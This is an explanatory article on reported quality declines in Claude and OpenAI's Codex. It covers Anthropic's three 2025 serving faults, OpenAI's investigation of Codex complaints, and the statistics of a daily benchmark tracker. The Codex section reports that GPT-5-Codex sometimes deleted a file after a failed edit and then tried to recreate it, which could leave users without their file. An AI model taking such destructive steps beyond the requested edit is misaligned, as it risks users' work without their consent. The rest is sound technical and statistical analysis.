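Training a model to be more capable can make its writing worse. IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026) reported that Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, gave this explanation in September 2026 for the decline in Claude's writing after Opus 4.6. Kernion said Anthropic had concentrated on maths and code, and had trained later models heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models. Because a language model can hold far more in working memory than a person can, this training favoured dense prose that other models understood easily and people did not. Kernion said Opus 5.5 had a better balance, but did not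 claim that it wrote better than Opus 4.6.

Style can be measured without measuring ability. Graphite, a marketing agency, compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 matched topics, using a score for how differently two collections of text use words. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a score of 0.052 for Opus 5.5 against the human articles, down from 0.064 for Opus 5, which means its vocabulary had moved closer to theirs. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did. The score is good evidence that the style changed, but a reader who finds the average human article dull may not consider the change an improvement.

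## Claude in August and September 2025: faults in serving an unchanged model

In August 2025, the month OpenAI launched GPT-5, Claude users also complained that Claude had become worse. They were largely right, although the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic traced the decline to three faults in its serving stack.

By late August, according to The Decoder, developers were sharing examples of broken or contradictory output on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the model. In a status notice on 29 August, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic admitted that a change to its serving stack had made some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. Willison found the admission notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, a second notice, *Model output quality* (2025),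 reported faults in the smaller models Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Anthropic published its full explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), on 17 September.

Anthropic marked the first incident as resolved on 30 August, but a different fault had its worst hour the next day. A Reddit user who complained that Anthropic had closed its incidents while Claude was still making mistakes may therefore have been right.

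### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can reach it through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, but Anthropic's standard is that users should get equally good answers from all three.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
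|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted token generation | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August | Not published |
| Corrupted token generation | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September | Not published |
| Compiler error in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September | Not published |
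| Compiler error in choosing tokens | Opus 3, probably | Until 12 September | Not published |

The compiler error may also have affected some Sonnet 4 requests, so users of that model could have encountered all three faults in the same week.

In August, Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window (the most text a model can take in at once), and a routing error sent some ordinary, shorter requests to them. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more to those servers, and the worst hour was on 31 August.

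Anthropic did not say why these servers gave worse answers to short requests, or how much worse the answers were. One common method of extending open-weight models to longer texts can make them worse at short ones, and something similar may have happened here. Anthropic's notice of 9 September described the fault as resolved, but the fix did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September, or Bedrock until 18 September. Some people who complained after the notice may therefore still have been affected by the fault.

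The corrupted tokens began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. A Thai greeting could appear in an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. A Thai word in an English reply is much stronger evidence of a fault than a feeling that Claude has become less clever.

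Serving faults often don't crash the system. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined bugs in five programs that run language models and found that more than 35% caused no crash. Their signs included strange characters, incoherent text and repeated passages, which a monitor that checks only for crashes would miss.

### How the likeliest token went missing

The compiler error occurred after the model had computed its probabilities, when the serving stack chose a token. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. This excludes unlikely tokens that would make the text nonsensical.

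To find the most likely tokens, the servers must sort the probabilities. This takes coordination because the model is spread over dozens of chips, each holding only part of the list. Anthropic therefore used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the top tokens quickly and may make mistakes among the least likely ones, where they should hardly matter. But the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU, had a hidden bug. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chips process together), the bug could make the shortcut drop the most likely token.

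Suppose Claude is writing Python and has produced "if x > 3". The model correctly assigns a probability of 0.96 to the colon that should come next, 0.02 to the word "and", and 0.02 to all other tokens together. If the serving stack then drops the colon from the candidates, "and" has a one-in-two chance of being chosen, which would add an unwanted condition to the program.

A workaround for an earlier problem had been hiding this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and added the workaround. It later traced that problem to rounding. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, while the compiler carried out some steps in a more precise 32-bit one. If one step put the highest probability at 0.9704 and another rounded it to 0.9688, the two steps could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, Anthropic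 deployed code that fixed the rounding and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary, which exposed the faulty shortcut.

The bug could come and go depending on what the chips had computed just before, or on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact search, accepting a small loss of efficiency. The exact search could slightly change which tokens near the threshold could be sampled, so Anthropic warned that some developers might want to readjust their top-p setting.

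### One user's bad week

The routing error affected people very unevenly because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so the user was likely to keep encountering the fault. Providers often keep a conversation on one server so that it can reuse work it has already done.

An example with invented success rates shows how an average hides this. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each, and Claude handles 80% of requests well on the right server but only 50% on the wrong one. In the sticky cases below, each person stays on one server.

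| Requests sent to the wrong server | People affected | Success rate for them | Success rate for everyone else | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 80% | 80% |
| 16%, spread evenly | 1,000 | 75.2% | – | 75.2% |
| 16%, sticky | 160 | 50% | 80% | 75.2% |
| 0.8%, sticky | 8 | 50% | 80% | 79.8% |

When 16% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by about five points, whether 1,000 users each lose about five points or 160 of them each lose 30. At the initial rate of 0.8%, the average falls by about a quarter of a point, although eight users still lose 30 points each. Identical runs of a coding benchmark can differ by about five points, so a single run could easily miss even the larger drop.

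About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. That share is lower than random misrouting would have produced. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance of at least one error in n requests would be 1 − 0.992ⁿ, which reaches 30% after about 45 requests. A coding agent can send that many during one or two tasks, so over a month random misrouting would have affected almost every regular user of Sonnet 4. Sticky routing concentrated the errors on fewer people. The calculation is rough because some Claude Code users were using Opus, which this fault did not affect.

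Anthropic did not publish how many bad replies those people received. The 30% includes both people who got a single bad reply and people who spent days on a faulty server. The second group was probably affected more than a count of bad replies would suggest, because one bad reply can make later replies in the same conversation worse.

Customers of the cloud services saw much less of the problem. On Bedrock, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults did not affect these services. A company using Claude through Vertex AI could therefore truthfully report no decline while a programmer using Claude Code truthfully reported a sudden, severe one.

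### Why the evaluations missed it

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model by hand, and releases the change to a small group. These checks did not catch the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if Claude writes a line with a syntax error, it may see the error message and correct the line, and a benchmark that grades only the finished program will still mark the task as a success.

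The evaluations also didn't run continuously on the live system. If a test's requests happen to reach the right servers, it won't detect that the router is sending other users' requests to the wrong ones. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which a small real decline is hard to distinguish from chance.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation. As Willison noted, Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the replies people were complaining about. The reports they received seemed contradictory because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

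Users' reports prompted the investigation. In early August, Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, but by the end of the month they were too frequent and persistent to dismiss. Anthropic later thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. Reports about Opus 3 also led it to roll back the token-selection change on that model, eight days after rolling it back on Haiku 3.5. Users could not have identified the causes themselves, because that required the deployment history and the ability to reproduce the errors on Anthropic's own hardware.

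Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and that it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised better tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy.

The programmer Mike Hearn thought this plan relied too much on evaluations. In a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), he said there appeared to be no unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer. A unit test could give the shortcut a list of probabilities and check that it always keeps the largest one. One such test might have missed this bug, which appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and debugging tools. But running the test with many batch sizes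 would have been more likely to catch it than checking whether the missing tokens lowered Claude's score on exam questions.

### Accusations of throttling

Anthropic denied ever lowering the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. The details of the postmortem make this fairly believable. Each fault began with a particular change and affected particular models, and inserting Thai words into answers would not save the company money. Still, nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic.

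People who suspected cost-cutting were partly right about the causes. Anthropic said in its first notice that it often changes its serving stack to improve efficiency and throughput, while intending to keep quality the same. An optimisation for speed produced the corrupted tokens, and the faulty shortcut was also meant to save time. According to InfoQ, Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged on LinkedIn that the company had also had capacity problems for much of July and August.

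The compiler error appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch size can depend on how many requests arrive at once. Heavy use could therefore have made the error more or less common without anyone deciding to lower quality. Anthropic did not say whether this happened, but a user who noticed worse answers at busy times may have been right.

Outsiders can test for such patterns by sending the same questions around the clock. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) tested a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o this way on one physics task and found daily and weekly cycles in its scores, but no overall drift. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the hour of day explained less than 0.11% of the variation in whether answers to the same question were correct. The second result covers more than one model and suggests that the time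 of day usually matters little, but neither experiment can show what happened to Claude in August 2025.

At the time, a developer could have compared Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's API with the nearly unaffected version on Vertex AI. To detect the fault reliably, the developer would have needed about 1,200 requests to each service when the fault was at its worst, and more than 400,000 to each at the initial rate. These estimates use the invented success rates above and assume that each request was routed independently. Even with a clear difference, the developer could not have told which part of the serving stack was at fault.

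Online discussion was a poor substitute for such a test. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts from before and after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 in August. The share of negative posts rose by 6.4 percentage points, and the share about declining performance rose by 6.8. The paper attributes the change partly to the fault Anthropic had admitted and partly to new weekly usage limits, which reached users in the same weeks. Some people had also expected the model to decline from the start. When Opus 4.1 came out, one user advised others to save screenshots as proof for when Anthropic quietly made it worse.

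In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blogger demanded that Anthropic publish its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. Eight days later, the postmortem gave many of the dates and some of the percentages. The blogger also complained that Opus 4.1 lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. On 9 September, Anthropic said it was still looking into reports about Opus 4.1, but the postmortem lists no fault in that model after 28 August. Any later failures could have been due to chance, ordinary limits of the model or a fault that Anthropic did not find.

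## OpenAI's Codex in autumn 2025: many complaints and no single large cause

In September 2025, while Anthropic was repairing Claude's servers, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex also began to report a decline. OpenAI investigated in October and found several small problems, but nothing that could account for all the complaints.

Codex runs as a command-line program on the user's computer, inside a code editor, or on OpenAI's machines through a web page. On 15 September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with further training for software engineering, and made it the default for tasks on the web. In the forum thread *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance* (2025), which includes a screenshot from 18 September, users complained of failed runs and of simple requests that took several hours. One user switched back to the earlier model and found that it performed a little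 better.

Another thread, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, came from a user who had been on the web version since its launch and dated the decline to around mid-September. The user reported that two-thirds of tasks now hung or ended with a message that Codex could not do them, whereas in August the user had produced over 300,000 lines of solid code. One contributor to *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance* had only recently come to Codex, because Claude Code had got worse, and so could tell that Codex was slow but not whether it had become slower.

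### A week of testing hypotheses

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) presented the Codex team's findings on 31 October. Public complaints had been increasing and the team did not understand them, so it assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full-time. The team's own use of Codex and its main product metrics had shown no immediate sign of a decline.

The signs that Codex was working well were weaker evidence than they seemed. Some OpenAI employees had been using a different set-up from the public, so their experience could have been better than customers' experience. OpenAI also said that daily use of Codex had grown more than tenfold since early August. If the metrics included total use, new users could easily have hidden the loss of dissatisfied ones.

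OpenAI moved all its employees to the public set-up for the investigation. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn a piece of code on or off for particular users, and began removing 80 more. That left fewer ways for two people with the same version of Codex to get different results. An improved /feedback command let users label a result as good or bad and describe what happened. Engineers could then trace the conversation to the exact hardware that ran the model, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

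From Monday to Friday, one group worked only on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one, until it could rule each one out or fix the problem.

| Suspected cause | How the team checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Evaluations on each type of hardware; analysis of which users came back | Slightly worse results on some older hardware |
| Compaction | Evaluations of sessions with different numbers of compactions | Worse results as the number rose |
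| Token sampling | Tracing of replies that switched language | A bug in under 0.25% of sessions |
| Command-line versions | Evaluations of every version from 0.40 onwards | No decline |
| Prompt changes | Evaluations of two months of changes | No decline |
| Web search | Evaluations of its effect | No decline |
| API | Review of over 100 code changes; comparison of the tokens sent to the model | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |

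The team also trained statistical models to predict whether users would return from hour to hour, using factors such as hardware, time of day and subscription. The results gave some support to the evaluations' evidence on hardware, and OpenAI took the older hardware out of service. Tibo does not say how much worse it was or how many requests it had handled.

The sampling bug was in code that restricts which tokens the model may produce, so that its output follows a required format. In one case, GPT-5-Codex began explaining some code in English and switched to Korean halfway through. If each session had a 0.25% chance of triggering the bug, about one in five people with 100 sessions would encounter it at least once. The bug would therefore have produced many genuine reports with little effect on Codex's average performance.

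The team also found that when an edit to a file failed, GPT-5-Codex sometimes deleted the file and tried to recreate it, which could leave the user without the file if something interrupted the second step. The model also retried slow commands with longer and longer time limits. That may explain why some users thought Codex was hanging, even though the team's records showed that response times had generally improved.

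### What the version tests left out

The tests of command-line versions started with 0.40, which made GPT-5-Codex the default model and switched on automatic compaction for it, according to OpenAI's release notes. The tests could show that Codex had not deteriorated since then, but not whether it had been better before 0.40.

Many users blamed GPT-5-Codex itself. Running the same tasks many times with GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex would have tested this, but Tibo reports no such comparison, so new weights remain a possible cause of the September complaints. OpenAI had also said at launch that it would regularly update the snapshot behind GPT-5-Codex, so the weights might have changed again in October.

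OpenAI changed Codex's prompts often. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Commit graph*, a log of changes to the code, recorded a new instruction to edit files only with a tool called apply_patch. In a small test, the model made an estimated 22% of its edits some other way before the change and none afterwards. OpenAI's release notes from early October show that developers soon removed the instruction. The team's evaluations of two months of prompt changes found no decline, so the prompt is unlikely to have caused the reported problems, at least on the kinds of task evaluated.

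### Compaction and a summary of a summary

Codex compacts a session by summarising the conversation when the context window is almost full. If the window fills up again, the model summarises a conversation that began with the earlier summary. *CliffCompaction* (2026), which presents another compaction method, notes that information losses compound from one summary to the next.

If each summary kept 90% of the details that still matter, such as an instruction not to touch the database, about 66% would remain after four compactions and about 43% after eight. The real rate of loss is unknown, but some sessions do reach these numbers of compactions. *TraceLab* (2026) examined 1,589 Codex sessions and found signs of compaction in 18.4% of them. The affected sessions averaged 4.2 compactions, and one in ten had eight or more. Only 4.5% of Claude sessions showed signs of compaction, probably because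 Claude's context window was longer.

Tibo says that evaluations confirmed the decline with repeated compaction, but not how large it was or whether the team held task difficulty constant. Difficulty matters because a session that fills its context window several times is probably on a hard task. Compaction does not have to make an agent worse. In *CliffCompaction*, agents using the paper's own rule-based method performed at least as well as agents that kept their full history, at a lower cost. OpenAI changed Codex to avoid summarising earlier summaries, and added a warning that long conversations and multiple compactions can make the model less accurate.

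The share of sessions with compaction had been rising, which can look like a change in the model. Suppose Codex succeeds in 80% of sessions without compaction and 60% of those with it. If the share with compaction rises from 5% to 20%, the overall success rate falls from 79% to 76%, even though the weights and the success rate for each kind of session are unchanged. A benchmark of tasks that fit within the context window would show no decline.

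The rise probably had more to do with version 0.40 than with users giving Codex longer jobs. Tibo found that the number of messages and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady for several weeks, so people don't seem to have been giving it much longer jobs. Version 0.40, however, began compacting GPT-5-Codex sessions automatically at 220,000 tokens. Previously, a user who ran out of space often had to begin a new session, which was inconvenient but gave the model a fresh start, much as pasting all the requirements into a new chat did in the experiments with split requests. Automatic compaction may have led people to stay in sessions that they would once have abandoned.

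Over time, Codex users connected more tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to give an AI model access to outside software and data. Each tool adds a description for the model to read and another option it can choose wrongly. Someone who had connected five tools since August would be comparing a complicated set-up with a simple one. Based on its evaluations, the team recommended keeping set-ups minimal, but it published no figures for how much the extra tools hurt performance.

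### Explanations that blame perception

A popular theory was that people had been so impressed by Codex that they gave it harder tasks, and then blamed the model when it failed. Apidog's *Is CodeX Getting Dumber?* quotes an unnamed user of X who thought this. The theory is plausible, but it is a conjecture. The number of tokens per session stayed steady, which is slight evidence against it, although harder tasks are not necessarily longer.

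There is better evidence that expectations rise, since voters in Chatbot Arena became harsher towards chat models that had not changed. But that happened gradually over many months, while people complained about GPT-5-Codex within days of its release. Publicity for a new model could raise expectations much faster, and one disappointed newcomer to Codex mentioned the hype, but nobody has measured that effect for Codex. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out, a worse product and higher standards lead to the same complaints, so more complaints can't show which one is responsible.

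Memory may also contribute to the complaints. A user is more likely to remember the day Codex deleted a file than the 30 days when its edits worked, and may treat that day as typical after an update. This too is conjecture for Codex, because no one compared users' memories with logs of their sessions.

Selective posting is harder to dismiss, because people with a working tool have little reason to start a thread about it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that 3.9% of posts in that Reddit forum in November 2023 came from people who perceived a recent drop in quality, compared with 5.0% late in the period it covers. So some people are nearly always saying that the product has just got worse, but these figures can't show how many satisfied users didn't post. In the thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a later poster for whom Codex worked "insanely well" asked the others which version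 and model they used, how it failed and how they wrote their prompts. Nobody supplied these details, which would have helped to separate the possible causes.

### How many users would have a bad week by chance?

Growth alone would have produced more complaints. Suppose each user has ten sessions a week, 20% of sessions fail, and failures are independent. The chance that four particular sessions in a row all fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Because such a run can start at any of the first seven sessions, the chance that a user has at least one in a week is higher, about 0.93%.

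| | Users | Sessions that fail | Users with four failures in a row that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 20% | 190 |
| Ten times as many users | 200,000 | 20% | 1,900 |
| Same users, worse agent | 20,000 | 25% | 430 |

In this example, tenfold growth with no decline produces far more users with four failures in a row than a real decline of five percentage points. Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). At the same failure rate, nearly 15,000 of them would have had four failures in a row each week, enough to fill many forum threads with complaints.

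Real failures tend to cluster, because someone stuck on a difficult bug will try it again and again, so the true number of bad runs would be higher. But chance can't explain everything. If two-thirds of tasks really failed, as *Codex is rapidly degrading* reports, and the usual failure rate was 20%, the probability of at least 20 independent failures in 30 tasks would be less than one in 20 million. The tasks weren't entirely independent, since the user ran the same job up to 12 times in parallel, but a persistent problem with the web version, the model or the project is a better explanation than bad luck.

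### The fault that the investigation missed

On 8 January 2026, the programmer John Zachary Fitch reported a fault that had been in Codex throughout the investigation. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch explains that the fault affected programs that Codex runs on a user's computer, such as Python. Many programs rely on shared libraries, which are files of ready-made code. On some computers, programs use a setting called LD_LIBRARY_PATH to find these libraries. Codex deleted that setting at startup, before it ran anything else.

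A scientific program that couldn't find its fast maths library might switch to a slow one, and a program that couldn't find its GPU library might use the CPU instead. Often no error message appeared. The same command would run quickly in the user's terminal and slowly inside Codex. In Fitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.239 seconds took 2.71, about 11 times as long.

OpenAI's records confirm the main points. A developer merged the change on 30 September 2025, and Fitch dates the first affected version to 1 October. The change turned on a set of security measures for everyone. OpenAI's fix, merged on 9 January, removed these measures from the command-line program. In the accompanying note, OpenAI wrote that it had added them as a precaution, not in response to a known threat. In its release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI thanked Fitch and acknowledged more than tenfold slowdowns,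 notably in programs that use a GPU.

Fitch also makes larger claims that these records do not support, including slowdowns of up to 300 times. He writes that OpenAI's team had investigated for weeks, but Tibo describes about one week of concentrated work.

The investigation had tested versions from both before and after 1 October, so its evaluations must have run on the faulty code. They probably didn't reveal the fault because their tasks did not depend on the deleted setting. Moving employees to the public version would have helped reveal it only if some of them had the affected computer setup and noticed the delay. The logs would not have recorded the deletion because it happened before logging began.

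The fault can't have caused the first complaints, which began about two weeks before it existed. It was in the command-line program, and many complaints concerned the web version. Most users didn't need the deleted setting, and neither OpenAI nor Fitch published how many did. The fault also slowed programs down without affecting the model's weights, so it can't directly explain bad code or a reply that switches to Korean.

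For the people it affected, however, the fault could have made tasks fail as well as slowing them down. Version 0.40 had set a default limit of 60 seconds for calls to connected tools. If Codex started a tool that normally took ten seconds and the fault made it 11 times slower, the call would exceed the limit and fail. The model might then try again or give up, and the user would see an agent that could no longer finish a familiar task. This might explain some of the repeated attempts with longer time limits that Tibo attributed to the model's persistence, although nobody has checked.

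The team's conclusion that many small problems had contributed is still reasonable for Codex users as a whole. But for a researcher whose programs had become 11 times slower, there was a single large cause, which remained for ten weeks after the report. Fitch's simplest test was to print the setting in the terminal and through Codex, and see whether the Codex result was empty.

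## Daily public benchmarks and false alarms in 2026

The evidence in the 2025 disputes over Claude and Codex came mostly from the companies' own records. This had already been a problem in August 2024, when Claude users complained and Anthropic replied that it had made no changes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the pipeline that served it (quoted in Willison, 2024). To check such a denial, a customer needs scores from the same test before and after the supposed decline.

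In January 2026, the company MarginLab published a tracker that produces such scores for Claude Code every day. Within weeks, it raised an alarm that was much harder to interpret than it looked.

### How the tracker works

Each day, MarginLab gives Claude Code 50 coding tasks and records its pass rate, the share it solves. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. In each task, the agent has to add a feature to an existing program so that new tests pass and the old features still work. MarginLab picked a subset that it thought models were less likely to have seen in training.

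According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab's most important design choice is to use the public command-line version of Claude Code rather than its own harness. The score therefore depends on the whole product that a programmer receives, but a lower score doesn't show which part changed. MarginLab also records running time, tool calls and tokens, which can help identify the cause. For example, if the pass rate and the number of output tokens fell on the same day, lower reasoning effort would be a plausible cause.

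Each task is a single-turn test, so the tracker can miss faults that appear only in long or resumed sessions. Its score stayed roughly steady in April 2026 while many users complained.

### The alarm of January 2026

In late January, the tracker showed that Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 54% of tasks in 655 runs over the previous 30 days, against a baseline of 58%. MarginLab labelled the drop statistically significant. The result set off a long discussion on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, and frontpage reproduces the thread.

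Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team wrote in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. He didn't say what the fault was. When asked whether Anthropic had its own tests for such declines, he said it did, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for so many kinds of work. Anthropic had since added tests for this fault.

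This doesn't confirm the alarm, because a fault of two or three days can hardly explain a drop in a 30-day average. Claude Code solved about 354 of the 655 tasks (54%), 26 fewer than it would have solved at 58%. If all 26 of those failures happened in two days, or 100 runs, the pass rate on those days must have fallen to 32%, or to 41% if they were spread over three days.

Nothing in the discussion suggests a collapse of that size. One commenter reported a daily rate of 50%, apparently the latest. Three days at 50% would account for 12 of the 26 missing successes. So the fault was real and may have lowered the score a little, but most of the reported drop needs another explanation.

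Users' impressions didn't help much. One wrote that the trouble had started before 26 January, and another that Opus felt as if it had gone back a generation. A third, who had been using Claude Code for about eight hours a day, thought it was getting better. There is also reason to be cautious about such reports. A developer of a different AI product said that several times, after the developer announced a change that hadn't reached users, users immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance.

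### How much a pass rate varies by chance

The remaining possibility is that there was little or no decline. To judge that, we need to know how much a pass rate varies when nothing has changed.

Count a solved task as 1 and a failed one as 0, and suppose the agent has a probability p of solving each task. The average result is then p. A success lies 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p, while a failure lies p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

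p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of successes in n runs has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the pass rate, and divides the variance by n². The square root of what remains is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured pass rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true rate of 58% and 50 runs, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50), or 7.0 percentage points. About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which is 13.7 points here, so an agent that never changes would score between 44% and 72% on most days. MarginLab's threshold for a single day was 14.0 points, and one commenter called it meaningless.

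Even a real drop of 14 points would trigger the daily alarm only about half the time, because chance would push half of the measurements above the threshold. A drop would have to be about 20 points to trigger the alarm on four days out of five. A real drop of four points would trigger it on about one day in twelve.

More runs help, but slowly, since the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number:

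| Runs | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant drop if the baseline is exact | Smallest significant drop if the baseline has equally many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 7.0 | 13.7 | 19.3 |
| 350 (one week) | 2.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 655 (the January alarm) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 1,500 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The last two rows correspond to a proposal by Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench. He objected in the discussion that 50 tasks once a day were too few and that much of the movement could be noise. He would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would detect a four-point drop within a day. MarginLab's developer estimated that even 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. At that rate, Press's version would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab was using a $200-a-month subscription.

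### Was the January drop significant?

The usual test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error to get z. If nothing has changed, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so a difference beyond those limits is conventionally called significant.

If the 58% baseline was exactly right, the only uncertainty comes from the 655 recent runs. Their standard error is 1.93 points, so the 4-point gap gives a z of 4 / 1.93, or about 2.1. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so MarginLab's label was correct under that assumption.

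The baseline was also a measurement, though. A commenter called crazygringo pointed out that MarginLab seemed to count the uncertainty on only one side of the comparison. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 655 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 655) = 0.027

or 2.7 points, and z falls to about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap like that about one time in seven, which isn't strong evidence of anything.

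MarginLab's later thresholds suggest that crazygringo was right about the method. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the tracker required a change of 4.8 points for 350 runs and 2.3 points for 1,400. The formula gives 5.2 and 2.6 points even with an exact baseline, so those thresholds don't account for error in the baseline.

The correct z therefore depends on how many runs the baseline contained. Another commenter asked what made that level the baseline, and nobody answered, but the model's release date limits how many runs it could have included. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, about 66 days before the alarm. Excluding the 30 days being tested leaves about 36 days, or 1,800 runs at 50 a day. With a baseline of 1,800 runs, z is about 1.8, and reaching the 1.96 threshold would have taken about 6,500.

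The real baseline was probably much smaller than 1,800 runs, because the public chart began on 8 January and 655 runs amount to only 13 full days of testing. Using the published figures and this formula, the January drop wasn't significant. The published percentages are rounded, though, so the true gap could have been nearly five points, which could have been significant with the largest possible baseline.

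### The same tasks, every day

The formula assumes that every run has the same probability of success. But some tasks are easy for the agent and others are nearly impossible, so if the tracker keeps reusing the same tasks, the results vary less than the formula predicts.

Suppose Claude Code always solves 22 of the 50 tasks, never solves 14, and solves the other 14 half the time. Its average is still 58%. But only the results on the 14 uncertain tasks can change from day to day, so the variance of the number solved is 14 × 0.25, or 3.5. The standard error is then 1.9 tasks, or 3.7 points, about half of what the simple formula gives.

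This weakens the sceptics' case, because with a mix of tasks like this one and a baseline from equally many runs of the same tasks, z for the January drop would be about 2.7, which is significant. Real coding agents probably lie somewhere in between. Bjarnason and colleagues found a spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs, somewhat smaller than the spread of about 5.5 to 7 points that the simple formula predicts for pass rates between 20% and 50%. Settling the question for January would require the pass rate of each task before and during the decline.

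Those results would also show how narrow the decline was. Two tasks out of 50 are worth four points. If a small change to the harness made Claude Code fail two tasks it had always solved, the tracker would show a lasting drop as large as January's. The drop would be real, but it would matter only to people whose work resembled those two tasks. Running the same 50 tasks thousands of times would make the result more certain but no more general. MarginLab would need more tasks to make it more general, and adding them is the more useful half of Press's proposal.

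Other factors make the score noisier than the formula predicts. Press mentioned that Anthropic's servers might be overloaded on some days, which could make many tasks fail together. Several people replied that a tracker should detect this kind of decline. Another commenter distinguished two cases, and I think the people who replied were right about one and wrong about the other.

If an overloaded service sends requests to a server that gives worse answers, users are affected too, and the benchmark score should fall. If the service only returns an error message, a person would wait and try again, but an automatic test might record a failure.

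If a tracker tests every day at the 5% significance level, an agent that never changes will still fall significantly below its baseline on about 2.5% of days. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.975³⁰, or about 53%. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a month near 5%, counting rises as well as falls, would require a daily threshold of about 22 points. Weekly and monthly averages overlap from one day to the next, so they produce fewer separate chances of a false alarm, but testing them every day will still produce more false alarms than the 5% level suggests.

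This gets worse if the agent happened to do well while MarginLab was measuring the baseline, because every later average will then look like a decline. One commenter suspected that MarginLab had chosen 8 January because it was a high point, though others replied that it was probably when the tests began.

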